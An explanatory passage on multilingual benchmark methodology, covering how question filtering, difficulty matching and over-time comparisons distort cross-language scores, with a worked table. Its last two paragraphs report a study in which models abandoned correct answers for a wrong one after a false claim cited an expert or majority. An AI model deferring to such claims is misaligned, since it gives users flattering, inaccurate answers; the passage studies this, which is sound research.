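A builder could still use DIF to measure the effect of a filter by testing the whole pool before filtering. Suppose DIF averages zero across all the candidates, but the kept questions favour Bengali by an average of 0.3 on the log-odds scale. The filter has then moved the gap by 0.3, or about 7 percentage points for a question with an even chance of a right answer. If the builder waits until after filtering, the test will compare the kept questions only with one another, so their DIF will again average about zero and the shift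 won't show up.

Matching questions by difficulty can help when each language has its own questions. Suppose 80% of the questions on a Bengali test and 50% of those on an English test are easy, and a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly in both languages. It scores 82% in Bengali and 70% in English. Comparing the easy and hard questions separately removes this false 12-point lead.

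The measure of difficulty has to come from outside the comparison, for example from people who are fluent in both languages. If the builder calls a question easy because models usually pass it in that language, the matching will remove real gaps too, because a model that is weak in Bengali would have more of its Bengali questions labelled hard. Matching also needs fresh answers, since results on questions selected for unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average on retesting, as they did with the second ImageNet test set.

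### When comparisons over time are safer

Many users of a benchmark only want to know whether a model has improved in one language. If the questions stay the same, a selection effect that lowers the old and new scores by the same amount does not change the difference between them. A rise from 57% to 67% can then be a good measure of progress even if both figures are too low.

This requires that neither model helped filter the questions and that the new model has not seen the answers in training. It works best if the improvement is similar on kept and rejected questions. In the 1,000-question example, suppose a new model raises every pass rate of 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the others at 0.9.

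| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whole pool | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B, whole pool | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A, kept questions | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| B, kept questions | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The benchmark correctly shows improvement in both languages, but it makes progress in A look five times as fast as in B, although the two are equal. The direction of change within a language is therefore more reliable than its size, and comparing sizes between languages brings back the original distortion. Even the direction can be wrong if a model improves on some kinds of question and gets worse on others.

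*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* uses a similar comparison within a language. The researchers asked four models each question once on its own and then in ten variants, most of which added a false claim about which answer someone else had chosen. When a model had first answered correctly, it switched to the named wrong answer 41.1% of the time if the claim cited an expert and 12.5% of the time if it cited a majority. Both claims named the same wrong option on the same question, so differences between question sets cannot explain the gap.

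Across four kinds of false claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 3.8% of the time in English and 24.0% in Tamil. The researchers do not attribute this difference to language, because the questions were different in the two languages.
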